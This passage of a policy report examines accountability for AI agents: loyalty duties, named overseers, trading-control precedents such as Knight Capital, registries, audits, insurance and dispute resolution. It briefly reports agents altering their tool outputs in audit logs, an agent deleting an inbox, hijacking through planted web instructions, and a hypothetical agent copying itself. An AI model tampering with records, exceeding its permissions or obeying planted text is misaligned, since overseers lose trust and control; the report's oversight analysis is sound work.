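Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty that would set enforceable standards for whose interests consumer AI agents serve and how they disclose paid influence. Human agents already have such a duty. For example, a homebuyer's estate agent who takes money from someone else generally has to tell the buyer and get their consent. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that if software does not legally count as an agent, it may owe no such duty and could put a merchant's payments ahead of the buyer's interests.

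Under existing law, a provider that claims to work for the shopper while secretly favouring merchants who pay may be guilty of a deceptive practice. PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that New York regulators are asking who pays when AI assistants recommend credit cards and bank accounts. But deception is hard to prove when nobody outside the company can see how the agent chose.

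Whether a new duty is worth its cost depends on how much it demands. Suppose commissions lead an agent to book a worse hotel for 4% of families, and each of those families gets $150 less value. The average harm across all bookings is $6. If disclosure and regular audits cost $0.50 per booking and prevent half the harm, they save families $3 per booking. A duty to show that every booking was the best available could require a person to review each one. If that review cost $8, it would cost more than the $6 of harm it could prevent.

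Another possibility is to ban commissions altogether. The Consumer Bankers Association's white paper suggests US mortgage law as a model. That law prohibits kickbacks for referring customers to services such as title insurance but allows payment for work actually done. A provider that lost a $40 commission on each holiday would have to replace that income, probably by charging families. Most of that charge would be a transfer rather than a net loss, since hotels would save the $40 and might lower their prices. But people who use an agent only because it is free could end up without one.

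The narrow version of the duty, with disclosure and audits, therefore looks easier to justify. But it would not have prevented the holiday booking mistake, because nothing in the example suggests that anyone paid the agent to choose the wrong weekend. A family with the wrong flights would need the duties of obedience and care, which human agents also owe their principals.

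## Named people answerable inside a firm

If a travel app refunds the family's $900, someone at the company still has to find out why its agent misread the dates and decide whether to switch the agent off in the meantime. Some regulators make firms name that person in advance. Naming someone changes little if that person, like the wholesaler's supervisor, can review only 1% of what the agents do.

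### What an overseer needs besides a title

An overseer needs effective authority over an agent, meaning the knowledge, time and power to stop a bad action. Personal consequences, such as a fine or a lost job, give the overseer a reason to use that authority. An overseer who faces consequences without the authority becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little control over.

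Philosophers who write about "meaningful human control" set a similar condition. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* explains that at least one person involved in designing or operating a system must understand what it can do and be well placed to take moral responsibility for it. That person need not be the one monitoring the system. The paper also lists a supervisor's tasks, taken from research on automation: planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result.

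These conditions make a practical test of any oversight job:

- Can the person explain what the agent may do, and tell when it is going wrong?
- Would they find out in time to prevent most of the loss, or have they set limits that software enforces for them?
- Can they stop the agent on their own authority?
- What do they stand to lose if they are careless?

The wholesaler's supervisor might pass on knowledge but fails on time, unless the supervisor also sets the limits.

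### Limits that work before anyone looks

Stock trading is the closest long-running precedent, because software there has for years sent orders faster than anyone can read them. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers with direct access to an exchange. The rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires them to set credit and capital limits in advance. Their systems must reject orders that exceed those limits, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake.

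The broker must keep these financial limits under its own direct and exclusive control, so it can't leave them to a customer or a software supplier. Surveillance staff must get immediate reports of completed trades. The chief executive must certify once a year that the controls comply with the rule.

This division of labour is sensible because a chief executive can't judge individual orders but can make sure that somebody has set and tested the limits. That did not happen at Knight Capital, a large US broker.

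### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers it was meant for. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

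The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until a counter showed that the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on, so when orders for the new programme reached the eighth server, they started Power Peg, which no longer stopped sending orders once the customer's order was filled.

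In 45 minutes, a fault in Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

People at Knight had several chances to catch the fault. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position came from.

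Knight's engineers then tried to fix the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The market access rule had been in force for a year. In its compliance review, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order router failed. That March, the chief executive had signed the annual certificate without noticing that it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error.

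Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The order was against the firm alone. The penalty was under 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the prospect of a fine was probably never the firm's main reason to be careful.

Staff might have prevented the loss by paying closer attention to the e-mails, but the cheapest remedies would have been a second technician to check the installation and a limit that stopped the orders automatically. A manager would have had to require both months earlier.

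### Registering the people behind an algorithm

Since January 2017, a US rule has required anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a stock-trading algorithm to pass the Series 57 exam and register as a securities trader. The rule also applies to anyone who supervises that work day to day. The SEC approved it in 2016, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, describes it in *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016).

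FINRA wanted each firm to have at least one registered person who understood both the trading strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the algorithm would comply with the rules. Junior developers usually do not have to register. A firm that buys an algorithm off the shelf still needs a registered person to monitor it, and the firm remains responsible for what the algorithm does.

The definition covers any automated system that generates orders, with no exception for language models, so an AI agent that buys shares for a US broker would probably already need a registered supervisor. This would not apply to an agent that only suggests shares to a person.

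However, registration might not have helped at Knight. FINRA generally does not count deploying an algorithm to a firm's live systems as designing or modifying it, so the technician who missed the eighth server could have done the same job without taking the exam.

### Europe's rules for the working day

EU rules are more detailed about how people do the job. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to employ enough staff who understand their trading algorithms and to evaluate those employees' skills regularly. Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge the traders. A person designated by senior management must approve each new algorithm or substantial update, and the firm must record who made each change and who approved it.

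While an algorithm trades, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor it. Their systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. At Knight's average rate, a five-second delay would still have allowed about 7,400 unwanted trades. The regulation therefore also requires a control that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated employee turns it back on.

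This could work for the wholesaler, whose system could stop agents from placing more than 30 orders with one supplier in an hour. The supervisor would then have to decide whether there was a good reason for the thirty-first order, but would not have to spot it among 12,000 transactions.

In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued non-binding guidance on how it expects national regulators to apply these rules. The law firm CMS explains in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that trading can count as algorithmic even if a person approves each order, because the software may have chosen the price or size. A firm that buys an algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. ESMA thinks algorithms should be explainable, but CMS notes that many AI tools may not be.

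### Britain's named executives

The UK's Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016 and expanded to about 48,000 other financial firms in December 2019. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager personally, but it must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

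Sanctions have been rare. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had opened 64 investigations under the regime and taken one enforcement action, according to a consultancy's information request reported in Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*. More than half of the investigations were still open, so the eventual rate could be higher. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* identifies the one action as the 2018 fine of more than £642,000 on Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower. That case had little to do with supervising software. In a later count, HSF Kramer (2024) found that the FCA closed 32 senior-manager cases between the start of 2022 and late 2024 and took action in two.

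The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, set a better precedent for AI agents. In 2023 it fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system in 2018. Abarca had not made sure that TSB got enough assurance from the supplier about the supplier's own readiness. An executive who relies on a supplier's word when deploying a bought-in AI agent could face a similar case.

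Few sanctions could mean that managers became more careful, or that the regulators find cases hard to prove. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's own evaluation in 2020, around 95% of firms surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour. Firms have an incentive to tell their regulator this, and the evaluation had no comparison group. The regime has clearly produced written records of who is responsible for what, but the evidence that it has made firms safer is much weaker.

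AI agents raise the question of what a reasonable step is when nobody approved the action. In July 2026 the FCA published a review of AI in consumer finance led by its executive director Sheldon Mills. It found that the regulatory framework "remains sound", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026). But Freshfields (2026) notes that the review also predicts increasing pressure on the Senior Managers Regime as AI begins to act for firms and customers. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman expects the regime to stay the same, with clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI. Until that clarification comes, an executive could reasonably start with the trading rules: preset limits, a record of approvals, and a tested way to shut the agent down.

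### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU AI Act's oversight duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that a person can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, a business that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The business must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it finds a serious risk.

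Most shopping agents, such as the dental practice's towel agent, fall outside these duties. The high-risk list includes systems that recruit, evaluate or dismiss workers, assess people's creditworthiness, or price life and health insurance. It does not include trading, although CMS notes that ESMA drew attention to the list's annual review. An agent like Luna, which interviewed applicants and recommended a dismissal, would probably be high-risk if it did this in the EU.

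The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under a broader duty that already applies, businesses must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with the systems.

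Article 26 is unusually direct about authority, but it doesn't limit how many decisions one overseer may handle. An employer could give a trained recruiter full power to overrule an agent, then send them 400 rejected applications a day to review. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that setting an agent's terms in advance can count as oversight under Article 14. If regulators agree, the employer could satisfy the Act with fewer reviews and better rules, though it would have to show that the rules worked.

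The company pays the Act's fines for breaking these duties, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An overseer who approves everything without checking it faces consequences only from their employer.

### Singapore's guidance for agents of every kind

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, released by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, is voluntary and covers agents in any business. It advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can access, and to decide which actions need a person's approval, such as irreversible payments or deletions. It also recommends training reviewers to recognise common failures and auditing whether their oversight still works. Unlike a rule about job titles, such audits could detect reviewers who start approving everything later in the day.

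The framework divides the work among senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users, while the organisation stays answerable for its agents. This suits a small firm that cannot employ a specialist, but each team can more easily assume that another is watching. The British regime avoids this problem by assigning a duty to one person.

| | Knowledge | Time to act | Power to stop | Personal consequences |
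|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Annual review of controls | Automatic limits | Broker must control the limits | Chief executive certifies, but only the firm paid in Knight's case |
| FINRA registration | Exam | Not addressed | Left to the firm | Possible fine, suspension or ban |
| EU trading rules | Required and regularly evaluated | Five-second alerts and automatic shut-off | Required | Mostly left to the firm |
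| UK Senior Managers Regime | Regulator approves the manager | Depends on "reasonable steps" | Usually comes with the post | Fines and bans, seldom used |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required | No cap on workload | Required | Left to the employer |
| Singapore's framework | Recommended | Approval at key points only | Recommended | Left to the employer |

The strongest arrangement would combine the EU's trading controls with a British-style senior manager responsible for them. British trading firms already have something close to this, because the UK kept the EU's trading rules after Brexit.

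### Who does this work now

Outside trading, most people who oversee agents seem to do it as part of another job. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of people who build agents, found that about two-thirds of the systems took no more than ten steps before a person had to intervene. This much human involvement doesn't require a new occupation. A claims handler who used to write replies now corrects the ones an agent writes. At Andon Market, a shop clerk decided when to ignore the AI manager.

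Trading firms have separate posts for approving, monitoring and restarting algorithms, partly because the law requires them. There is less evidence of equivalent posts for AI agents, even in finance. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, says member firms most often use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. FINRA suggests that firms trying agents consider where a person should approve the agents' actions and how to track what the agents do. It has not created a new kind of registration for the people involved.

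The clearest growth is in jobs setting up agents. Forward-deployed engineers work inside a customer's business, adapting an AI system to its data and procedures. Monthly advertisements for them rose more than 800% between January and September 2025, according to figures from the job site Indeed reported by the Financial Times, though the percentage is a poor guide to how many such jobs exist. These engineers often decide what an agent can access and when it must ask a person, which gives them much of the practical authority over it. But many work for the AI supplier and leave once the system is running. The customer then needs someone on its own staff who knows why the limits were set as they were.

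Job titles don't reliably show how much control a person has over an AI agent. An "AI operations manager" might design the agent's limits or might spend the day approving its actions. To find out which, researchers would have to watch people work and record how often they change or stop what an agent does.

### Should agents' supervisors need a licence?

A licence could give supervisors some independence. An accountant who refuses to sign false accounts can point to professional rules and the risk of losing the right to practise. A person supervising an AI agent has no such backing when a manager wants to skip a safety check. Licensing would also create a record that follows careless people from one employer to the next and guarantee some minimum knowledge.

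Licensing the supervisor need not cost much relative to the losses at stake. Suppose a licence raised the wholesaler's cost for its supervisor from $300 to $360 a day. Using risk scores, the supervisor finds about 12 errors a day that would each cost roughly $60, so the licence would pay for itself if it helped the supervisor find one more a day. But if customers bear most of the losses, the wholesaler has no financial reason to pay for a supervisor, licensed or not.

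The main argument against licensing is that failures often have causes other than ignorance. Knight's staff lacked a second check, a screen that showed the limit, and instructions for disconnecting the system, and an exam would have supplied none of these. An exam on AI agents would also go out of date quickly, and a general one could not cover how a particular firm's agent fails. And licensing would make a supervisor who had no time to review anything an even more convincing scapegoat.

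Licensing is reasonable for the small group of people whose agents can do great harm to outsiders within minutes, as trading systems can, or whose agents decide whether people get jobs or credit. Licensing everyone who directs an agent would be absurd, since that would include the dental practice's manager. FINRA's approach is a workable model for the small group because it registers only the few people primarily responsible for a system, not everyone who works with it. Even for this group, regulators should first require automatic limits and a working off switch, which protect customers whether or not the supervisor has passed an exam.

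## Registries, auditors, insurers and arbitrators

People outside a firm can't see who supervises its agents or whether the off switch works. A glove supplier that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent doesn't know whose agent it is, whether it has a spending limit, or who will pay if the order is a mistake. Outside institutions answer such questions about human traders and could do the same for agents.

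| Institution | What goes in | What it decides | Sanction | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Proof of who runs an agent | Whether to list the agent | Removal from the list | A banned owner returns under a new name |
| Auditor | Logs and test results | Whether the agent meets a standard | No certificate | The company under audit pays the bill |
| Insurer | Tests, usage and past losses | Whether to offer cover, and the price | A higher premium or no cover | Many customers claim at once |
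| Arbitrator or court | Evidence about one dispute | Who pays | An order to pay | One side holds the evidence |

### What an agent's ID would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. Two copies of an agent can behave differently because they have different instructions or someone has hijacked one, so the supplier couldn't learn much from the model's name alone. The ID combines a unique identifier with information such as safety certificates, past incidents and the company that runs the agent.

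An ID could also link an agent to any others it creates. In one of the paper's examples, a scammer's agent uses different companies to start several more agents, which phone victims. Investigators could follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The dental practice could use the same kind of link to trace a lost delivery through a chain of five agents.

The supplier would need to check that nobody had altered the ID in transit, that its stated author had issued it, and that it belonged to this agent. Digital signatures can do much of this, but they can't ensure that the ID's contents are accurate. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model's risks.

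Few people will present an ID for their AI agent unless required to. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require one for large financial transactions, and that online services could slow down requests from agents without one. They recommend only limited trials for now, partly because IDs threaten privacy by letting a company track someone's agent from shop to shop, much as cookies track a browser. People who run agents on their own computers would also need an easy way to get an ID, or shops might turn their agents away.

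### Know Your Agent

"Know your customer" rules require banks to establish who their customers are. Know Your Agent checks extend this to software by establishing whose agent is acting and what it may do. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) treats these checks as one part of a larger record that should show who authorised a payment, under what mandate, and whether the service was delivered.

Commerce has parts of such a system but no common register, and each part covers only the companies that join it. Visa ties its payment tokens to a particular agent, American Express requires registration for the protection it has promised against errors, and shops that adopt Web Bot Auth can verify an agent's signed requests.

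*AICID* (2026) describes a simple prototype register for scientific publishing. It gives each AI system that contributes to research a permanent number and a public page, which must list the system's model, version and human operator. A similar register for shopping agents would at least tell merchants whom to contact.

### A known owner and a good record

An agent's registration can identify its owner but doesn't show how the agent behaves. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents that use the Ethereum blockchain, therefore has separate registries for identity, reputation and validation.

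However, the two kinds of information depend on each other. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a market in which an agent with a bad record can start again under a new name. Suppose a good reputation earns an agent's owner an extra $1,000 a month, and the agent would need six months to earn the same trust under a new name. Cheating then costs the owner about $6,000 in lost business. If customers trust the agent with $10,000 at a time, the owner gains about $4,000 by taking the money and starting over. A better reputation brings in more business, which increases both what the owner would lose by cheating and what the owner could steal.

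A deposit of more than $4,000, forfeited for cheating, would remove the gain from cheating. But honest owners would have to lock up the same amount, and Gatta and colleagues find that this extra cost can affect how much effort owners put into good service.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents issue their own identities and use their reputations as collateral for loans. Reputation is poor collateral if the borrower can easily replace it, which is a serious problem for this proposal. A register of agents' legal owners would make replacing a reputation harder.

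### What an auditor can show

Besides checking logs of what an agent did, people can test it to get an idea of what it will do next. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of test. In a performance evaluation, testers give the agent realistic tasks and count its failures. In red teaming, they try to make the agent do harm, which shows how bad a failure could get. In chaos testing, they corrupt one agent's output to see whether the other agents contain the problem or spread it.

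An auditor might ask a travel app's agent to make 1,000 trial bookings. An agent that gets the dates wrong 0.4% of the time should make about four mistakes, but one with twice that error rate would still make four or fewer about one time in ten. Even a fairly large test can therefore miss a big difference. The result also goes out of date when the company changes the model.

The logs need to come from software that the agent can't alter. Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated July's Hugging Face break-in. They found that agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed (cited in Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026, *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*).

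The company that wants a certificate usually pays the auditor, so a lenient auditor may keep the client and lose little more than some reputation when the agent fails. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in the UK alone sell AI assurance, but Trout and colleagues think the national body that checks auditors has accredited few, if any, of them.

The standards also differ in what they require. ISO 42001, an international standard, covers how a company manages AI and does not mention hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework recommends safeguards against them but has no certification. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards and bases certification on test results, with new tests every quarter.

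Three employees of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which writes the AIUC-1 standard, co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, one of them as lead author. AIUC also arranges audits and sells insurance at prices that reflect how safe the system is, according to Fortune (2025). Selling insurance gives AIUC a reason to want accurate audits, but it also profits if insurers and customers come to treat AIUC-1 as a requirement.

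An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that develop the most powerful models, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law does not require audits of everyday commercial agents. The developer of the travel app's model might face an audit every year while nobody outside the app company checked how the app's agent read dates.

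### What insurers covered in 2026

Many businesses have some insurance for their agents by accident. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents came from older policies that did not mention AI. The insurance industry calls this "silent coverage". Insurers never priced the risk, and a court may not uphold the customer's cover.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from liability coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, filed optional clauses effective January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The clauses' definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create content or responses, which is broad enough to include agents. W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of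 such exclusions.

Other policies now cover AI explicitly. In January, Armilla AI (2026), which writes policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, announced limits of up to $25 million per organisation, with cover for autonomous agents. Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* describes a joint product with the insurer Chaucer. Chaucer's policy covers hacking and failures of technology services, while Armilla's covers an agent's harmful actions when no cyberattack has occurred. Preset rules divide losses between the two policies, which could matter when an attacker uses planted text to hijack an agent.

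These announcements show which policies are on sale but not how readily the insurers pay claims. The highest limit Trout and colleagues found was $50 million, and they describe the new policies as expensive and often narrow.

### The price of insuring one agent

Suppose the travel app makes 10,000 bookings a year. Its automated check leaves errors in 0.4% of them, and each error costs $900 to fix. Expected claims are 40 × $900, or $36,000 a year. If the insurer needs a quarter of the premium for its costs and profit, it charges $36,000 ÷ 0.75, or $48,000 a year ($4.80 a booking). Trout and colleagues use a similar formula, with adjustments for the agent's safeguards, its industry, and the chance of many claims at once.

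The hard part is estimating the 0.4%. Insurers normally use past claims, but agents change too quickly for old claims to be a good guide. Trout and colleagues would use performance evaluations to estimate how often an agent fails and red teaming to estimate the worst losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to derive the loss figures from records of agents' behaviour. The actuary James Li points out that those records are often poor. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes a case in which an agent deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, and it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why.

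Insurance can also make a company careless, which economists call moral hazard. The app's automated check costs $1,000 a year and prevents 160 errors. With full cover at a fixed premium, the app could save $1,000 by dropping the check, and the insurer would pay an extra $144,000 in claims. A deductible, the part of each loss that the customer bears, gives the app a reason to keep the check. If the app pays the first $300 of every error, dropping the check costs it $48,000. The deductible also reduces the premium to $32,000.

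The insurer also has to tell careful apps from careless ones. Suppose half the apps have an error rate of 0.4%, and the other half have no check and an error rate of 2%. If the insurer can't distinguish them, it has to charge everyone $144,000. Careful apps may go without insurance at that price, and if they do, the insurer has to charge the rest $240,000. A reliable audit could prevent this problem, which is called adverse selection.

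### One bad week

Suppose the insurer covers 100 apps like the careful one, again with no deductible. It collects $4.8 million a year and expects to pay $3.6 million in claims. If errors are independent, total claims will stay within about $115,000 of the expected $3.6 million in 19 years out of 20.

But apps that use the same model don't fail independently. Three providers supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose 40 of the 100 apps share a model, and a faulty update puts the wrong dates on half of their bookings for a week. Those roughly 3,850 bad bookings cost nearly $3.5 million, bringing the year's claims to about $7 million, far more than the insurer collected.

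A week like this once in ten years would raise average claims by only about a tenth. But the insurer needs the money in that year, so it has to hold much more capital or pay another insurer to share the risk, and its customers pay for either. Signing up another 100 apps doesn't help if the same proportion of them use the faulty model.

Most app developers keep a backup model from another provider, which Trout and colleagues count as some protection. A backup is useful when the main model goes offline, but less useful when the model keeps running and makes a mistake, such as booking the wrong weekend, because nobody knows to switch.

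Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. That protects the insurer but leaves each of the 40 apps with an uninsured loss of about $87,000. The apps may recover little from the model's developer. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 capped liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. The exclusion is also hard to apply, because someone has to work out whether the model or the app's own instructions caused the error, perhaps by running the same requests through the model without the app.

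### Selling a guaranteed result

Catalini and colleagues expect some software companies to effectively become insurers. If the law makes companies pay for their agents' failures, they argue, companies will compete on their ability to guarantee results instead of on what their agents can do, because computing power makes those capabilities cheap for everyone. They call this "Liability-as-a-Service" and the product an "indemnified outcome". The travel app would sell a holiday on the right dates and promise to pay if it got them wrong.

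To do this profitably, a company needs enough capital to pay when agents fail and reliable data on correct results, which makes the agents' work cheaper to check. Catalini and colleagues predict that top experts may cluster in a few dominant "underwriters of record", leaving everyone else to buy unguaranteed automation. Trout and colleagues are more doubtful that data gives a lasting advantage, because they expect records of past losses to go out of date quickly.

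American Express's promise to cover agents' errors is an early, limited example. Concentration could also make correlated failures worse. If three companies guaranteed most agents' work and each relied on a single model, a bad update could cause so many claims at once that the guarantor went bankrupt and couldn't pay them.

### Deposits that pay automatically

Another way to make sure that money is available is to collect it in advance. Hua and colleagues built a system in which an agent's provider deposits money behind specific promises, such as never paying a merchant outside an approved list. It works like this:

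1. The provider writes the promise as a test that software can run, and puts the deposit into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out under fixed rules.
2. While the agent works, the software around it records each action and sends the user a signature that would expose later changes to the record.
3. A user who suspects a breach files a claim and puts down a small bond.
4. The provider has three days to hand over the record. An independent verifier checks it against the signatures and runs the test.
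5. If the agent broke the promise, or the record is missing or altered, the user gets a fixed payment and the bond back. Otherwise the provider keeps the bond.

The three-day rule is valuable because it stops a provider from winning a dispute because it lost the evidence. In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a breach in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when the agents' software recorded permissions and important actions in a structured form. Before that, the evidence was often buried in conversation.

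It also raised false alarms in 7.4% of cases with the better records. That could be a big problem for an agent that usually keeps its promises. If 1% of the travel app's 10,000 bookings broke a promise, the system would catch about 80 of the 100 breaches but also flag more than 700 bookings that broke no promise.

The deposit can also run out. Claims are paid in the order people file them, so if the travel app had deposited $10,000 and owed $200 for each breach, the fifty-first family would have to wait for the provider to add more money. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could forfeit computing time instead, but computing time would be of little use to a family with the wrong flights.

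Automatic payment suits only promises that software can test. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) therefore sorts harms into those that a deposit can settle automatically, those that need an arbitrator, and those it excludes. A payment to an unapproved merchant could belong in the first group, while a complaint that a hotel is 40 minutes from the beach would need an arbitrator.

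### Evidence in a dispute over judgement

To decide whether the agent chose that hotel badly, an arbitrator would need more than the receipt and the mandate. Useful evidence would include:

- everything the family told the agent, including answers to its questions
- the hotels, prices and descriptions that the agent saw at the time
- the version of the model and the instructions the app gave it
- any payment that the hotel or booking site made for a higher ranking
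- what a competent travel agent might have booked with the same budget

The second item disappears fastest, because web pages change. Trout and colleagues point out that a page with planted instructions may be gone by the time anyone investigates. The app could save a copy of each page the agent used, at least until the family's deadline to complain passed.

With those copies, and as long as the old model is still available, an arbitrator could have the same agent repeat the choice 20 times. If it picked the distant hotel only once, the original booking was probably a rare mistake. Picking it 19 times would mean the agent probably misinterprets "near the beach", and other families may have the same complaint. That result would make it harder for the provider to call the booking an unforeseeable accident, though neither result would settle who should pay.

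### Could AI decide small claims?

Paying a person to spend several hours on a $900 dispute can easily cost more than the dispute is worth. Suppose a human decision costs $300 and an AI decision costs $2. Having people decide 1,000 claims would cost $300,000. If AI decided all of them and a person heard appeals in 10%, it would cost $32,000.

This arrangement is weak because appeals correct only the mistakes that someone challenges. Suppose the AI gets 80 claims wrong, 40 against families and 40 against providers. Providers have lawyers and see many claims, so they might appeal all 40. If only ten of the families appeal, the other 30 lose $27,000 between them, even if the human judge decides every appeal correctly.

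Free appeals for consumers would help. People could also review a random sample of unappealed decisions and publish how often each side wrongly lost. Reviewing 200 decisions would cost $60,000, which still leaves most of the savings. Like any AI checker, the AI judge should run on a different model from the agent whose work it judges. The provider should not choose the judge, because an arbitrator has an incentive to favor a business that sends it cases every month.

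AI seems a reasonable first judge of whether a booking matched the written dates. It is less suitable for disputes over what "near the beach" meant, at least until reviews show that it decides them about as well as people do. In both cases, the person hearing the appeal should see the original evidence as well as the AI's summary.

### Who should write the standards

Companies can write good safety standards when they pay for accidents. In 1894, US property insurers, worried about fires from electrical equipment, founded Underwriters Laboratories to test it. Certification was voluntary at first, but building codes later required it for some products. In 1996, Underwriters Laboratories published a standard for a device that detects dangerous electrical arcs, and the national code required the device three years later. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to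 about 46,000 in 2019, although other improvements in wiring and appliances probably contributed.

Those insurers wanted strict standards because they paid when a building burned down, but an agent's liability insurer pays only when the law makes its customer pay. If the family has no claim for its $900, the insurer loses nothing when the app misreads a date, so it has little reason to require a test for that error. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers' incentives depend on the liability rules. This supports Wagman's objection that companies writing private standards would rather have someone else bear the loss.

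Governments have a different weakness, which is that they act slowly. The EU has postponed its oversight duties for high-risk AI, while AIUC revises its standard every quarter. Private bodies are therefore better placed to choose the technical tests, as long as public law already establishes who pays when an agent fails.

Some proposals would go further and have courts presume that a company with a certified product had met its legal duty of care. That would encourage companies to get certified. But if the standard had no test for dates, the certificate could make it harder for the family to win a claim about that mistake.

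*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* identifies gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary groups can close, so governments may also have to act. The lack of data on agents' failures is probably one of these gaps. US insurers may legally pool their claims data, but Trout and colleagues say that competition discourages it. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging findings to avoid lawsuits. They want governments to require companies to disclose severe incidents. Wrong hotel bookings are unlikely to count as severe, so regulators would need a separate rule to make travel apps publish how often their agents book the wrong dates.

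## Companies run by AI and owned by people

Insurance, deposits and court orders depend on a person or company with money to pay, and an AI agent is neither. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. The company would hold money, sign contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name.

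### Thin and thick identity

The paper opens with an imagined accident in 2030. A homeowner taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up the internet connection. The app's agent makes 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents and an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision or whom it was working for.

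"Thin" identity links each of an AI agent's actions to a human principal, so a court can ask whether that person was careless. Know Your Agent checks serve the same purpose. Arbel and colleagues expect people to resist being identified, because they could be sued over what their agents do.

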